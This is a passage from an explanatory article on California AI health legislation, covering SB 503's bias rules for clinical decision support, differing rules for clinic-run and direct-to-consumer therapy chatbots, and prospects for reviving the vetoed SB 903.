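The intake bot will also have to comply with SB 503, another law Newsom signed in September, which takes effect in January 2027. Unlike SB 903, which had no rule on bias, SB 503 requires developers of clinical decision support systems and the clinics that use them to make reasonable efforts to identify systems that pose a foreseeable risk of bias, and to take reasonable steps to reduce it. Developers must also tell clinics how they evaluated a system and summarize the data they used to train it. If the Bakersfield bot consistently ranked Spanish speakers as less urgent because it misread their descriptions of distress, the clinic could have a problem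 under SB 503 even if a therapist could change each ranking.

Oddly, the same chatbot can therefore face stricter rules inside a clinic than outside one. If the Bakersfield clinic gave its patients the "AI therapist" app and let it treat them unsupervised, the clinic would risk violating AB 1979. The app's maker could sell the same conversations directly to those patients without violating AB 1979's clinical rules. Holding clinics to a higher standard makes some sense, because patients trust them more. But a clinic's patient also has a clinician nearby who might notice harmful advice, while the app's subscriber may have nobody to do so.

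### Prospects for another bill

The Legislature can override a veto with a two-thirds vote in each house, or 27 senators and 54 Assembly members. SB 903 passed with far more votes than that, but overrides are rare, and legislators who support a bill do not necessarily want to defy the governor over it. In LegiScan's last recorded action, the veto was awaiting consideration in the Senate. Unfinished bills do not carry over to the two-year session that opens in December 2026, so a new attempt would require a new bill.

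After vetoing AB 1064, Newsom signed its replacement, SB 1119, within a year. He will not be able to sign a replacement for SB 903, because he leaves office in January 2027. He has said he plans to stay involved with legislative leaders in his remaining months to help prevent a full policy reset under the next administration, according to CBS News' *Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit* (2026). His invitation to keep working on professional judgment does not bind his successor.

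Padilla or another legislator could propose SB 903's advertising ban by itself in a new bill, which would address the app without slowing down clinics. Rules for triage could go into a separate bill, so the hospitals' objections would not put the ban at risk.

Federal policy could also affect a future bill. While Newsom was deciding on the last of the year's AI bills, executives of leading AI companies met President Trump in Washington and endorsed an approach that favors industry self-regulation over government oversight, according to WilmerHale. Nonalgorithmic's account of the SB 903 veto does not mention federal policy as a reason, and Newsom signed more than 20 other AI laws around the same time.
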